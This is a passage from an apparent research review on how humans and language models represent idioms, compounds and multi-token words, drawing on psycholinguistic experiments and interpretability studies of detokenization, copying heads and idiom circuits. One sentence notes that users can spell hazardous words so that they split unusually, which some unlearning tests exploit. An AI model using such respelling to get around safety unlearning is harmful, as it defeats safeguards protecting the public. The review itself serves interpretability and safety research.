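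Cutting and Bock (1997), in *That's the way the cookie bounces*, provoked speech errors by briefly showing speakers two idioms and then, after a short delay, asking for one of them. A speaker shown "kick the bucket" and "meet your maker" might say "meet the bucket". Idioms with the same grammatical structure interfered with each other more than idioms with different structures. Words also tended to replace words of the same grammatical class, such as nouns for nouns and verbs for verbs. Neither pattern makes sense if an idiom is a fixed string. A second experiment indicated that the literal meanings of the words were active during production. A third found no difference in errors between decomposable idioms and nondecomposable ones, whose words contribute nothing to the meaning. Even nondecomposable idioms therefore seem to contain their words as separate items.

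Errors might arise in an unusual way, so Sprenger and colleagues studied fluent speech. Sixteen Dutch students learned to say a phrase whenever they saw a particular name. Some phrases were idioms, such as "viel buiten de boot" (literally "fell outside the boat", meaning to be excluded). Others were literal phrases with the same noun, such as "ging met de boot" ("took the boat"). As the name appeared, the students heard either the noun from the phrase or an unrelated word. The table gives the average time before they began to speak.

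| | Unrelated word | Noun from the phrase | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal phrase | 890 ms | 833 ms | 57 ms |
| Idiom | 922 ms | 807 ms | 115 ms |

Hearing "boot" helped with both kinds of phrase, so speakers must retrieve the noun as a separate word even in an idiom, but it saved twice as much time with idioms. The researchers suggest that "boot" activates an entry for the whole idiom, which then activates the remaining words, whereas a literal phrase has no shared entry to do this. The size of the difference is uncertain, because about half of the extra saving came from idioms being 32 milliseconds slower than literal phrases after an unrelated word, and that gap was not statistically reliable on its own. But the students had just memorised the literal phrases too, which may have made those phrases more like idioms and reduced the difference.

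In a second experiment, students completed idioms such as "Jan viel door de …" ("Jan fell through the …"), where the missing word is "mand" ("basket") and the idiom means that Jan failed or was exposed. They answered about 76 milliseconds faster after hearing a word related to the literal meaning of the answer, such as "korf", another word for a basket, than after hearing an unrelated word. This implies that the idiom uses the same memory entry for "basket" as literal speech does. A third experiment tested whether preparing to say "mand" made students faster at reading "korf" aloud. The gain was at most 11 milliseconds, and it was reliable across both speakers and idioms at only one of the four delays tested. The experiments therefore provide considerably stronger evidence that an idiom's words can be reached through their literal meanings than that saying an idiom activates those meanings.

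### An entry linked to ordinary words

These results led to a hybrid view, in which an idiom has its own entry in memory but is linked to the same words people use in other phrases. In Cutting and Bock's model of speaking, a speaker who wants to say that somebody died activates the entry for "kick the bucket", along with competitors such as "meet your maker". The entry then activates the ordinary words "kick" and "bucket", and a grammatical frame that puts them in order. In a literal phrase, each word's own meaning activates it. Sprenger and colleagues replace the general frame with a "superlemma", a unit that holds one idiom's grammatical restrictions. For example, "kick the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning in the passive, "the bucket was kicked". They also wanted the network to work in both directions, from meaning to words in speaking and from words to meaning in listening.

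Titone and Connine (1999), in *On the compositional and noncompositional nature of idiomatic expressions*, proposed a hybrid model of comprehension and supported it with an eye-tracking experiment. In a hybrid model, a reader both retrieves the idiom's stored meaning and analyses its words. This explains how Gibbs could find fast access to figurative meanings while Cacciari and Tabossi found that literal meanings were active too. The model resembles the parallel routes proposed for compounds, except that the parts remain active after the reader has found the whole.

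The idea of a hybrid entry could plausibly extend to technical names. An entry for "mustard gas" would hold the meaning that its parts can't supply and still be linked to the ordinary words "mustard" and "gas". However, none of the experiments tested technical names, and most used familiar idioms built around a verb.

### Regular phrases that people meet often

Opaque idioms have to be stored in some form, however often people use them. To test whether frequent use alone leads people to store a phrase, researchers need phrases whose meaning can be worked out from the words. In 2010, Arnon and Snider compared pairs of four-word phrases such as "don't have to worry" and "don't have to wait". The first is much more common, but the words and shorter sequences within the two phrases are closely matched in frequency. People were faster to decide that the more common phrase was possible in English.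 The effect appeared among rarer phrases as well as very common ones, and the researchers found no frequency threshold for it.

In 2011, Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and van Heuven used a tighter control, tracking people's eyes as they read phrases such as "bride and groom" and the reverse, "groom and bride". Both versions contain the same words and mean the same thing, so word frequency can't explain a difference in reading speed. People read more frequent phrases faster, and they read the conventional order faster even after accounting for phrase frequency. *Experience counts*, an introduction to research on frequency in language, lists both experiments among several that found frequency effects for multiword phrases.

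Pairs joined by "and" are useful because speakers have general preferences about their order, such as putting the shorter word first ("bread and butter") and mentioning men before women ("king and queen"). "Bride and groom" goes against the second preference, so people must have learned something about that specific pair. According to Houghton and colleagues, Morgan and Levy found in 2016 that general preferences determine which order people favour in rare pairs, while experience with the specific pair determines it in frequent ones. Their 2024 work indicated that experience gradually matters more as a pair becomes more common.

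A simple calculation illustrates how such a shift could happen without any switch from one process to another. Suppose that a general preference for men first counts as much as ten earlier encounters, seven of them with the man first. If someone has met a pair *n* times, with the man first on *k* of those occasions, the expected share of the man-first order is:

(7 + *k*) / (10 + *n*)

After two encounters, both with the woman first, the share is 7/12, or 58 percent, so the general preference still wins. After a hundred such encounters it is 7/110, or about 6 percent. Nothing has changed except the amount of experience. (Morgan and Levy's own statistical models are more elaborate.)

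### Stored phrases or practised composition

People may process "don't have to worry" quickly because they have practice combining its parts, as with compounds, and not because they store it as a unit. A reader who has learned that "groom" often follows "bride and" can also predict the last word without storing the whole phrase. Preferences about word order require memory for a particular pair, but that memory could consist of links between the words.

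In 2013, Baayen, Hendrix and Ramscar trained a letters-to-meanings network, like the one for compounds, on about 300,000 four-word phrases from a collection of British English. The network had no entries for phrases, but it still reproduced the effect of phrase frequency that Arnon and Snider had found. Faster responses to frequent phrases therefore can't establish that people store them as wholes.

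Pronunciation provides somewhat better evidence. Houghton and colleagues cite a 1999 finding by Bybee and Scheibman that speakers shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in the rarer "I don't go". They argue that this difference would be hard to explain if both phrases drew on a single entry for "don't". A stored "I don't know" could have its own shortened pronunciation. But speakers also hurry through words that listeners can easily predict, and movements made in sequence run together with practice, so the shortening doesn't require a stored phrase either.

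A more decisive test is whether words become harder to notice when they appear in frequent phrases. Practice in combining words should make them easier to notice, or at least no harder. But if a frequent phrase has its own entry, that entry may compete with its parts for the listener's attention, much as few people notice "up" when they hear "cup". Kapatsinski and Radicke reported such a test in a chapter of *Formulaic Language* (Corrigan, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2009). People listened to speech and responded whenever they heard "up", whether inside a word or in a phrase consisting of a verb and "up", such as "pick up".

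Response times for the phrases followed a U-shape. People detected "up" faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but were slower again in the most frequent phrases. Both theories predict the faster responses at medium frequency, because a familiar verb helps the listener anticipate "up", but practised composition does not explain why responses slowed again in the most frequent phrases. Houghton and colleagues, who adapted this test for language models, report that a 2025 experiment by Houghton found the same pattern in phrases where the verb makes "up" highly predictable.

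The slowdown could have other causes. Speakers may pronounce "up" less clearly in very common phrases, as they do with "don't", and a slurred "up" would take longer to detect even if people always composed the phrase. The meaning of "up" also fades in some frequent phrases, since nothing moves upward when people "give up". This is a weaker explanation, because the task was to detect a sound, and "up" has no meaning of its own inside "cup" either. The finding also covers only one short word and applies only to the most frequent phrases. It is still the best evidence that people store regular phrases, because it is the only result that practice alone would not produce.

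People were slower to hear "up" in the most frequent phrases, but they could still detect it. So storing a phrase seems to weaken access to its parts without removing it, just as the words of an idiom remain available alongside the idiom's own entry. Storage therefore appears to be a matter of degree. A phrase's entry can strengthen with each use, but its effects may become visible only once they outweigh the benefit of anticipating the word. In a wider survey of research on language and the brain, Rambelli (2024) also finds no sharp boundary between stored sequences and productive patterns. Rambelli argues that people understand new expressions by analogy with familiar ones, which would mean that they use stored phrases to compose the meaning of new ones.

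If the same holds for weapons vocabulary, an arms inspector should have a stronger memory entry for a regular phrase like "chemical weapon" than someone who rarely reads about the subject. Both people would need an entry for "mustard gas", because its meaning can't be worked out from its words. The individual words in both phrases would stay active for both people, so evidence that a phrase is stored whole would not show that people had stopped using its parts to understand it.

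## How language models turn several tokens into one unit

A reader can see "north" and "east" in "northeastern", but Llama-2-7b receives the word as the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which refers to a compass direction. The model must identify the word before it can use its meaning, a process researchers call detokenization. This is the simplest case in which several tokens become one unit, and so far the evidence for it comes from ordinary words and names.

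### From pieces to a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) proposed that detokenization has two steps. Attention first brings information about the word's earlier tokens to the last token's position. The MLPs at that position then retrieve a representation of the whole word and add it to the hidden state.

"From Tokens to Words" tested whether a model's hidden states differ between words and nonwords. The study took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then used the hidden state at the last piece to decide whether each string was a word. It did little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89 percent accuracy by layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61 percent, so the difference depends on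 the word being complete and not just on its pieces often occurring together. The classifier's mistakes included labeling the rare word "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

To test whether the hidden state identifies a particular word, the researchers took words that normally have their own token and split them, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80 percent of the time. For misspelled words, it was the correctly spelled word's about 40 percent of the time.

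A word that the tokenizer always splits, such as "unhappiness", has no embedding of its own. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each such word, then prompted the model to repeat the word, with this one vector in its place. Using vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may have no unit for those words, or this method may be unable to find it.

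The evidence for the first step, in which attention gathers the pieces, comes from layers 1 and 2, where the last piece of a word attends to the piece before it much more than a single-token word attends to the word before it. In most later layers, the last piece attends less than the single-token word does. The evidence for the second step comes from the MLPs. When a word was misspelled, the correct word became recognisable in MLP outputs a few layers before it became recognisable in the hidden state. Removing the outputs that matched the whole word, which came from only about 5 percent of layers, reduced the share of words that could be recovered from the hidden state from 85 percent to 18 percent. Removing the same number of outputs at random made little difference.

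The same removal also made the model worse at recalling facts. When the researchers split country names in two, the model still named the right capital 88 percent of the time. Random removals reduced this to 74 percent, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41 percent. A model therefore often needs to assemble a name before it can retrieve a fact about what it refers to.

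### Which components assemble the word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular components. They gave a model the same word as one token and as two, then measured the similarity between the two hidden states at the end of the word, near the top of the network. The model handled some splits much better than others. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7b predicted continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78 percent of the time among the fifth of splits with the most similar hidden states, and 24 percent of the time among the least similar fifth.

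They used activation patching to find the components responsible, running a model on two inputs and copying one component's output from the first run into the second. They chose pairs of splits that shared a token. For example, "po" plus "or" gives a good representation of "poor", while "err" plus "or" gives a bad one of "error". Since both end in "or", the hidden states at the last position start out the same, and any later difference must come through attention.

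Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since researchers count from zero) from the successful run into the failed one pulled the result towards the successful run's word. Average similarity to that word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where the successful run itself scored 0.91. The share of the gap closed was therefore:

(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53 percent

Other pairs shared their first token, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention carried nearly the same information in both runs. Copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53 percent. The two results support the view that attention delivers information about the first token and the MLP combines it with information about the last.

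Most of the effect of attention in layer 1 comes from three of its 32 heads, and the vectors these heads add point only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word. The effect is also much larger for pieces of words than for neighbouring words in general. When Busigin and Pinter patched layer 1 attention between pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", they closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. We wouldn't expect a model to store "a cat" as a unit, so we can't infer from this comparison how the layer treats a fixed phrase like "mustard gas".

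The two teams disagree about whether the MLP retrieves a stored word or composes one. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by numbers from 0 to 4. The quality of the word's representation rose and then fell smoothly, peaking when the output was at its normal strength. They conclude that the MLP transforms its input continuously rather than looking up a discrete entry. Scaling the output is weak evidence for this, because adding half of a single stored vector would also move the hidden state part of the way. A better test would vary the input gradually and see whether the output switched from one word to another. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors, sometimes from different layers, combining to form a word. Both teams' experiments show that early MLPs are necessary, but not whether each word has its own entry.

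Busigin and Pinter found the two-step pattern in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. In Llama-2-7b, a two-piece word was mostly assembled by layer 2 and a six-piece word by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. Two-piece words took one to five layers in models that encode the relative positions of tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. These depths are shallower than those Kaplan and colleagues reported, probably because the measurements differ. Later layers can finish the word using information that the last position holds well before its hidden state resembles the word's embedding.

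Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token, because they needed the intact word for comparison. They note that this excludes rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which assembly probably matters most. Much hazardous vocabulary belongs to this group. The failures also matter for safety because a user can spell a word so that it splits unusually, which some tests of unlearning exploit. Developers may be able to detect such failures early, since a linear probe on layer 2 distinguished the best splits from the worst in ordinary sentences with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

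### What disappears at the last token

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied which information is missing from the last token of a word or name. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained five linear probes on the hidden states from about 428,000 tokens of varied text. One probe predicted the current token, one predicted the next token, and the other three each predicted one of the three previous tokens.

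They then applied the probes to sentences about people, places and works that the model could complete correctly. At most positions, the probes for the current and previous tokens stayed fairly accurate through the early layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a name. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes would soon fail to identify "Star" as the previous token, or even "Wars" as the current one, from the hidden state at "Wars". The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. Accuracy also dropped sharply at the last token of ordinary words that take several tokens.

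The loss of information at the last token makes sense if the model replaces "Star" and "Wars" with a representation of the film. If it kept them as two separate words, there would be no reason for information about either to disappear there. A shortage of names in the probes' training data is an unlikely explanation, because the probes should then have failed at the first and middle tokens too. The names were also about as rare in the training text as the other sequences in the test.

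"Erasure" is a slightly misleading term, because a linear probe can miss information that the model still holds. A probe finds information only if the model encodes it in the same way across many contexts. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model could often write out all the pieces of a word from a single hidden state, so the spelling was still recoverable. The model seems to have stopped representing the pieces as separate tokens, much as a person can think of "northeastern" without thinking of its letters and still spell it when asked.

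Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the units in a text. Let *δ* be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. For each token in a candidate sequence, they take *δ* for the tokens one and two places earlier. Falls count in the sequence's favour if the earlier token lies inside it and against it if the token lies outside. They add the fall for the last token's own identity. For a sequence of *n* tokens, the score is:

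*ψ* = (last token's own *δ* + sum of *δ* inside − sum of *δ* outside) / (1 + 2*n*)

Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose that every fall inside the word is 0.8 and every fall for a token before the word is 0.1. The whole word has three inside falls, the last token's own fall and three outside falls, so it scores (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7, or about 0.41. The fragment "g" plus "ary" scores (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1) / 5, or −0.02, because "Cal" is now outside the sequence and its two falls are subtracted. The score therefore favours complete words over parts of them.

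The researchers divided documents into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. This let them list what they call a model's implicit vocabulary, the units that the model treats as single items but the tokenizer splits. In an article about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists" scored highest, followed closely by the phrase "low bass". The method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 45 percent of them were words or names made up of several tokens.

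The method recovers less than 2 percent of the multi-token words and names in the text. It also did worse on Llama-3-8b, where only 5 percent of the sequences it found were such words or names. Some of the others were plausible phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", which might mean that a model with a larger token vocabulary forms larger units. But others were arbitrary fragments, including one that ran from a full stop through "After the Games she commented" to an opening quotation mark. The erasure effect is good evidence that models fuse the pieces of many words and names, but the score is too unreliable to show whether a model stores a particular expression, such as the name of a weapon, as a unit.

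### Two kinds of copying head

If the last token of a word holds a representation of the whole word, another part of the model could retrieve the word from there in one step. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes attention heads that copy whole words and appear to do this. Earlier research had found heads that copy token by token and named them induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head looks up the token that followed it and makes that token more likely. It can repeat a string of nonsense this way, but it is less clear how it could help translate a French word of four tokens into an English word of two.

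The researchers took the idea of two routes from psychology. Some theories of reading propose one route that turns letters into sounds and another that goes straight from the whole word to its meaning. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", apparently because only the second route still worked.

To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a name or word, such as "waxwing" (the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"). The random string then appeared again, followed only by "w". They also made a corrupted version with a different first half, so that there was nothing to copy. From the intact prompt, they took one head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.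 The concept copying score of a head is how much this raises the probability of the second token of the word, averaged over 1,024 examples:

concept copying score = average of [*P*("ax" with the head's output inserted) − *P*("ax" without it)]

The next token at that position is "w", so a head that helps with "ax" must carry information about more than the next token. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the next one rose. They also checked whether heads could carry two random tokens at once. The largest effects were at most a third of those for real names, so the concept heads aren't just copying longer strings.

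Token heads and concept heads attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window", the next token to write. Its concept heads attended to "ane", where the probes suggest the fused word would be. Across all heads, token copying scores were positively correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept copying scores with attention to the end of the word (0.44).

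The concept heads seem to carry meaning rather than spelling. In Llama-2-7b, the researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". For some language pairs, moving the outputs of another type of head, which represents the task, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

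### Removing each kind of head

In the main test, the model saw a numbered list of ten words and had to complete a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. The researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on ordinary text. They did this in four models trained on very different amounts of text.

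| Model | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 | Nonsense copying fails; translation, synonyms and antonyms survive | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer; nonsense copying survives |
| Llama-3-8b | More than 15 | Similar | Similar |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 | Similar | Tasks about meaning suffer most, but nonsense copying suffers too |
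| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 | Tasks about meaning suffer as well | Tasks about meaning suffer most |

The effect is easiest to see in running text. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and prompted it to repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. It paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping "not without pleasure". After the same removal, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line program that does the same thing, but none of the other three models produced an equivalent program. When the text was a list of unrelated words, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of them, so models don't reliably reproduce a text's meaning after losing token heads.

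### What a double dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs only the first task and another impairs only the second. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, which could arise because one task is harder. If nonsense copying were just a harder version of translation, any damage should affect nonsense copying first. But in Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads affected translation and left nonsense copying intact, so difficulty alone can't explain both results.

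Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still share some mechanisms. Both may depend on the same earlier layers, and damage to those layers would impair both. A double dissociation also doesn't prove that there are exactly two mechanisms, or that the boundary between them is sharp. Heads could vary continuously from mostly verbatim to mostly semantic copying, and removing the heads at either end would still produce much the same dissociation.

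The researchers ranked token heads by how well they copied random tokens, so removing these heads would be expected to ruin that copying. The more informative result is that the model could still translate without them. The result for concept heads is less circular, because the researchers chose these heads for copying names and then found that synonyms and antonyms depended on them too.

Some heads behave like both token heads and concept heads. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends to the ends of words, and some concept heads attend to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. The two sets of top-ranked heads overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, whose ablation results are also less clean, than in the Llama models. The researchers have no firm explanation for Pythia,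 but they note that it was trained on far less text than the others and that its two routes may be partly fused. If so, the routes' independence would develop with training rather than being a fixed feature of language models.

Copying ordinary English words can't distinguish the routes, because the model can still do it when either kind of head alone is removed. Removing both kinds at once would be a better test, since the model should then fail if these routes are the only two ways to copy such words. The distinction between the routes is also weaker for single-token words. For these words, removing concept heads did less damage to translation from French, which suggests that token heads can help with meaning when one token is the whole word.

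Evidence from training also bears on whether concept heads and token-copying heads are independent. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads were first good at copying tokens, so one kind of head may develop from the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model must become good at verbatim copying first. They trained two models of a billion parameters each on the same text, but gave one no training signal on the roughly 32 percent of tokens that it could have predicted by copying an earlier repetition. By the end of training, that model was 66 percent less accurate than the other at repeating random strings.

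It still developed concept heads. On 34 tasks whose answers it couldn't simply copy, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, it averaged 19.5 percent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1. To check that the missing signal hadn't simply reduced the amount of training, they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. Early in training, that model copied as well as the ordinary one. A model therefore doesn't need strong verbatim copying to work with meaning. However, the two models compared on these tasks were small and got most answers wrong, averaging only 4 and 6 percent on translation, the task most closely associated with concept heads.

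### One hidden state, two kinds of information

The two kinds of head can be separate without the model storing a word twice, because both could read from the same hidden state. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this in Llama-2-7b. An attention head has fixed weights that determine which information it takes from a hidden state and passes on. The researchers added up these weights for the top 80 concept heads and used the result to filter the hidden states of single words. They made a second filter from the top 80 token heads.

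The researchers tested the filters on analogies. If hidden states represent meaning consistently, taking the vector for "Athens", subtracting "Greece" and adding "China" should give a vector close to "Beijing". The right word was closest 47 percent of the time with unfiltered hidden states and 80 percent of the time with the concept filter. The token filter worked better for changes of spelling, such as using the difference between "code" and "coding" to get from "dance" to "dancing". Both filters worked for plural nouns, perhaps because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling, but only the token filter worked for plural verbs. The filters still worked when the researchers reduced them to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions in a hidden state.

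This supports the premise that the two routes use partly different directions, at least for common words. A probe using a direction for a word's spelling might miss synonyms that a probe using a direction for its meaning could detect.

These experiments concern how models copy and assemble words and names. They do not show that a model has two stores of hazardous knowledge. A token head can copy "mustard gas" from one line of a prompt to the next whether or not the model has learned anything about the substance, just as it can copy nonsense. A concept head carries the meaning of an expression to another position, but facts about the thing may be stored elsewhere. The experiment on capital cities is the most relevant to safety, because interfering with the assembly of a country's name made it harder for the model to recall a fact about the country. But every prompt contained the name, so the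 experiment tested only one way of reaching the fact.

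## How language models represent idioms, compounds and frequent phrases

A language model can take "kick the bucket" to mean dying or kicking a pail, and its continuation shows which reading it favoured. Idioms are therefore useful for testing whether a model holds a stored meaning and a composed one at the same time, because experimenters can disable part of the model and see which reading this weakens. Compounds and regular phrases rarely have two distinct readings, so the evidence about them comes mostly from comparing hidden states and is harder to interpret.

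### How a model retrieves an idiom's meaning

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 245 English idioms that also have plausible literal meanings, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers. It puts each idiom in a sentence that stops just before a word that would show which meaning is intended, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" would fit the figurative reading, and "angry" the literal one.

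To find words that signal each idiom's figurative or literal meaning, they gave a larger model a paraphrase of each meaning. For "kick the bucket", one paraphrase used "die" and the other used "kick the container". They kept the 20 next tokens that each paraphrase favoured most strongly over the other. A sentence's figurative score *F* is the total probability of the 20 tokens from the figurative paraphrase, and its literal score *L* is the total for the 20 from the literal paraphrase.

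They then disabled the attention or the MLP of one layer at a time at the idiom's tokens, replacing its output with the average over all the idiom sentences. Only the early layers had much effect. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered *F* by 0.30 and raised *L* by 0.16, and disabling the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 also lowered *F* and raised *L*. From layer 4 onwards, disabling either component had almost no effect.

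The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. General damage to the model wouldn't explain why the literal score rose. The same operation in layer 1 also did significantly less harm to the paraphrases, which contain no idiom. But every kind of sentence depended on the MLP in layer 0.

Oh and colleagues also tried to create a figurative reading of the literal paraphrase by inserting the outputs of the early MLPs and of 20 attention heads from the idiom sentence. On average, *F* rose by 0.17 and *L* fell by 0.29, while inserting randomly chosen components changed each score by less than 0.01. The effect varied a lot between idioms (the standard deviations were 0.49 for *F* and 0.58 for *L*), so these components may be enough to produce a figurative reading for only some idioms.

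### How the literal meaning survives

Oh and colleagues looked at "because", the first token after the idiom, to find out how the figurative and literal readings reach the prediction. From layer 4 onwards, its hidden state resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. They replaced this hidden state with the one from each paraphrase. In a second pair of experiments, they replaced the hidden states at the idiom's own tokens but restored the original state at "because", so that any effect had to bypass that token. The table gives the largest changes in any layer.

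| Replacement | Change in *F* | Change in *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative paraphrase, at "because" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Literal paraphrase, at "because" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Figurative paraphrase, bypassing "because" | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Literal paraphrase, bypassing "because" | −0.10 | +0.10 |

They conclude that the path through "because" mainly carries the figurative reading, and that a direct path from the idiom to the prediction mainly carries the literal one. The evidence is stronger for the direct path, where removing the literal reading lowered *L* by 0.25 and removing the figurative reading lowered *F* by only 0.10. At "because" the two drops were nearly equal. The "direct" path may be less direct than its name suggests, because "he" and "was" come between the idiom and the prediction, and the experiment did not stop them from carrying information.

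Adding a sentence before the idiom changed the balance between the readings. After "His breath rattled after every step", disabling an early MLP lowered *F* by as much as 0.62. After a sentence about a vending machine that kept someone's coins, which favoured literal kicking, disabling the MLP in layer 1 still lowered *F* by 0.33. The model had evidently begun to retrieve the figurative meaning even in this context, much as Gibbs suggested human readers do.

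Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moved the interpretation towards the literal reading, since disabling it after the vending-machine sentence raised *F* and lowered *L*. The researchers kept only the idioms for which context had shifted the model's predictions in the right direction. The results therefore show how a model resolves the ambiguity when it succeeds, but not how often it fails.

### Idiom heads in Gemma 2-2B

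Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, examined how attention connects the words of eight idioms in Gemma 2-2B, a model with 26 layers. For "That was a piece of cake", he measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token and the one from "That was easy". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. By layer 4 the similarity was about 0.6, but for altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake" it stayed below about 0.45.

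Gomes then used path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces individual connections between components. While the model processed the idiom, he replaced one connection at a time with its value from the altered sentence. If the similarity to "That was easy" hardly changed, he kept the replacement. The connections that he couldn't replace without a noticeable change made up the idiom's circuit. He chose the cutoff for a noticeable change partly by judgement, usually between 0.004 and 0.008.

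In most of the circuits, the important exchanges of information between an idiom's words happened in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged over layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the last token, which makes sense because the words before it, such as "a piece of", could continue in many ways. Head 0 of layer 2 was part of six of the eight circuits, and replacing its connections lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. "A piece of cake" depended mainly on a head in layer 1, and no head had a large effect for "rocket science". Gomes calls the heads that recur across idioms "idiom heads".

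Recurring heads might mean that the model marks idioms as a group, so Gomes tested this in head 0 of layer 2. A head attends strongly from one token to an earlier one when the later token's "query" vector has a large dot product with the earlier token's "key" vector. The product was 72 for "bucket" with "kicked" and 81 for "sack" with "hit". For pairs of words from different idioms, it ranged from 0 to 50. Attention weights grow exponentially with these products, so differences of this size have a large effect on attention.

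The head therefore responds to particular pairs of words, and Gomes found no general "idiom direction". The head can also respond to similar words. "Buckets" and "pail" had an average product of 66 with "kicked", almost as high as "bucket", so this head alone cannot distinguish the idiom from a literal sentence about a pail.

Earlier processing also makes an idiom's words attend to each other more in later heads, an effect Gomes calls augmented reception. For example, changing "the" to "a" in "kicked the bucket" affected how "bucket" attended to "kicked". Even the function word seems to help determine whether the model treats the other two words as belonging together.

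### Where the two idiom studies agree

Both studies find that models retrieve figurative meaning in the early layers and that a limited set of attention heads contributes much of this retrieval. Gomes deliberately left the MLPs out of his circuits, but Oh and colleagues found that disabling early MLPs removes the figurative reading. Together, the studies suggest that models process idioms in the same two steps as detokenization, first attention, then MLPs.

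The studies agree less about the literal reading. Gomes assumes it stays available, partly because the similarity to "That was easy" remains well below 1, but only Oh and colleagues traced it to the model's prediction. Their result fits the hybrid view of human idioms, in which the entry for the whole idiom stays linked to ordinary words.

This is good causal evidence that models retrieve idiomatic meanings as units, but it doesn't show whether each idiom has one entry or several smaller associations that work together. Technical names may behave differently. "Mustard gas" is as opaque as many idioms, but it has no everyday literal use to compete with the stored meaning. Neither study tested a name of this kind.

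### Whether models separate opaque compounds from transparent ones

A model that stores the meanings of idiomatic compounds should represent "grey matter" much like "brain", and "crocodile tears" quite differently from "alligator sobs", which replaces each word with a near-synonym. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, which people had rated from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional). The researchers placed each compound in several sentences, replaced it with different expressions, and measured how much the vectors changed.

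The models did poorly. A compound's vector should be equally close to that of a true synonym whether the compound is rated opaque or transparent. In natural English sentences, however, the vectors of more transparent compounds were closer to those of their synonyms. The correlation between similarity and transparency ratings was 0.36 for Llama-2-13B and 0.67 for a multilingual version of BERT, an older model. When whole sentences were compared, even random replacements gave high similarities, mostly because the sentences shared all their other words. He and colleagues conclude that the models relied on superficial clues from the words and did not represent idiomatic meaning accurately.

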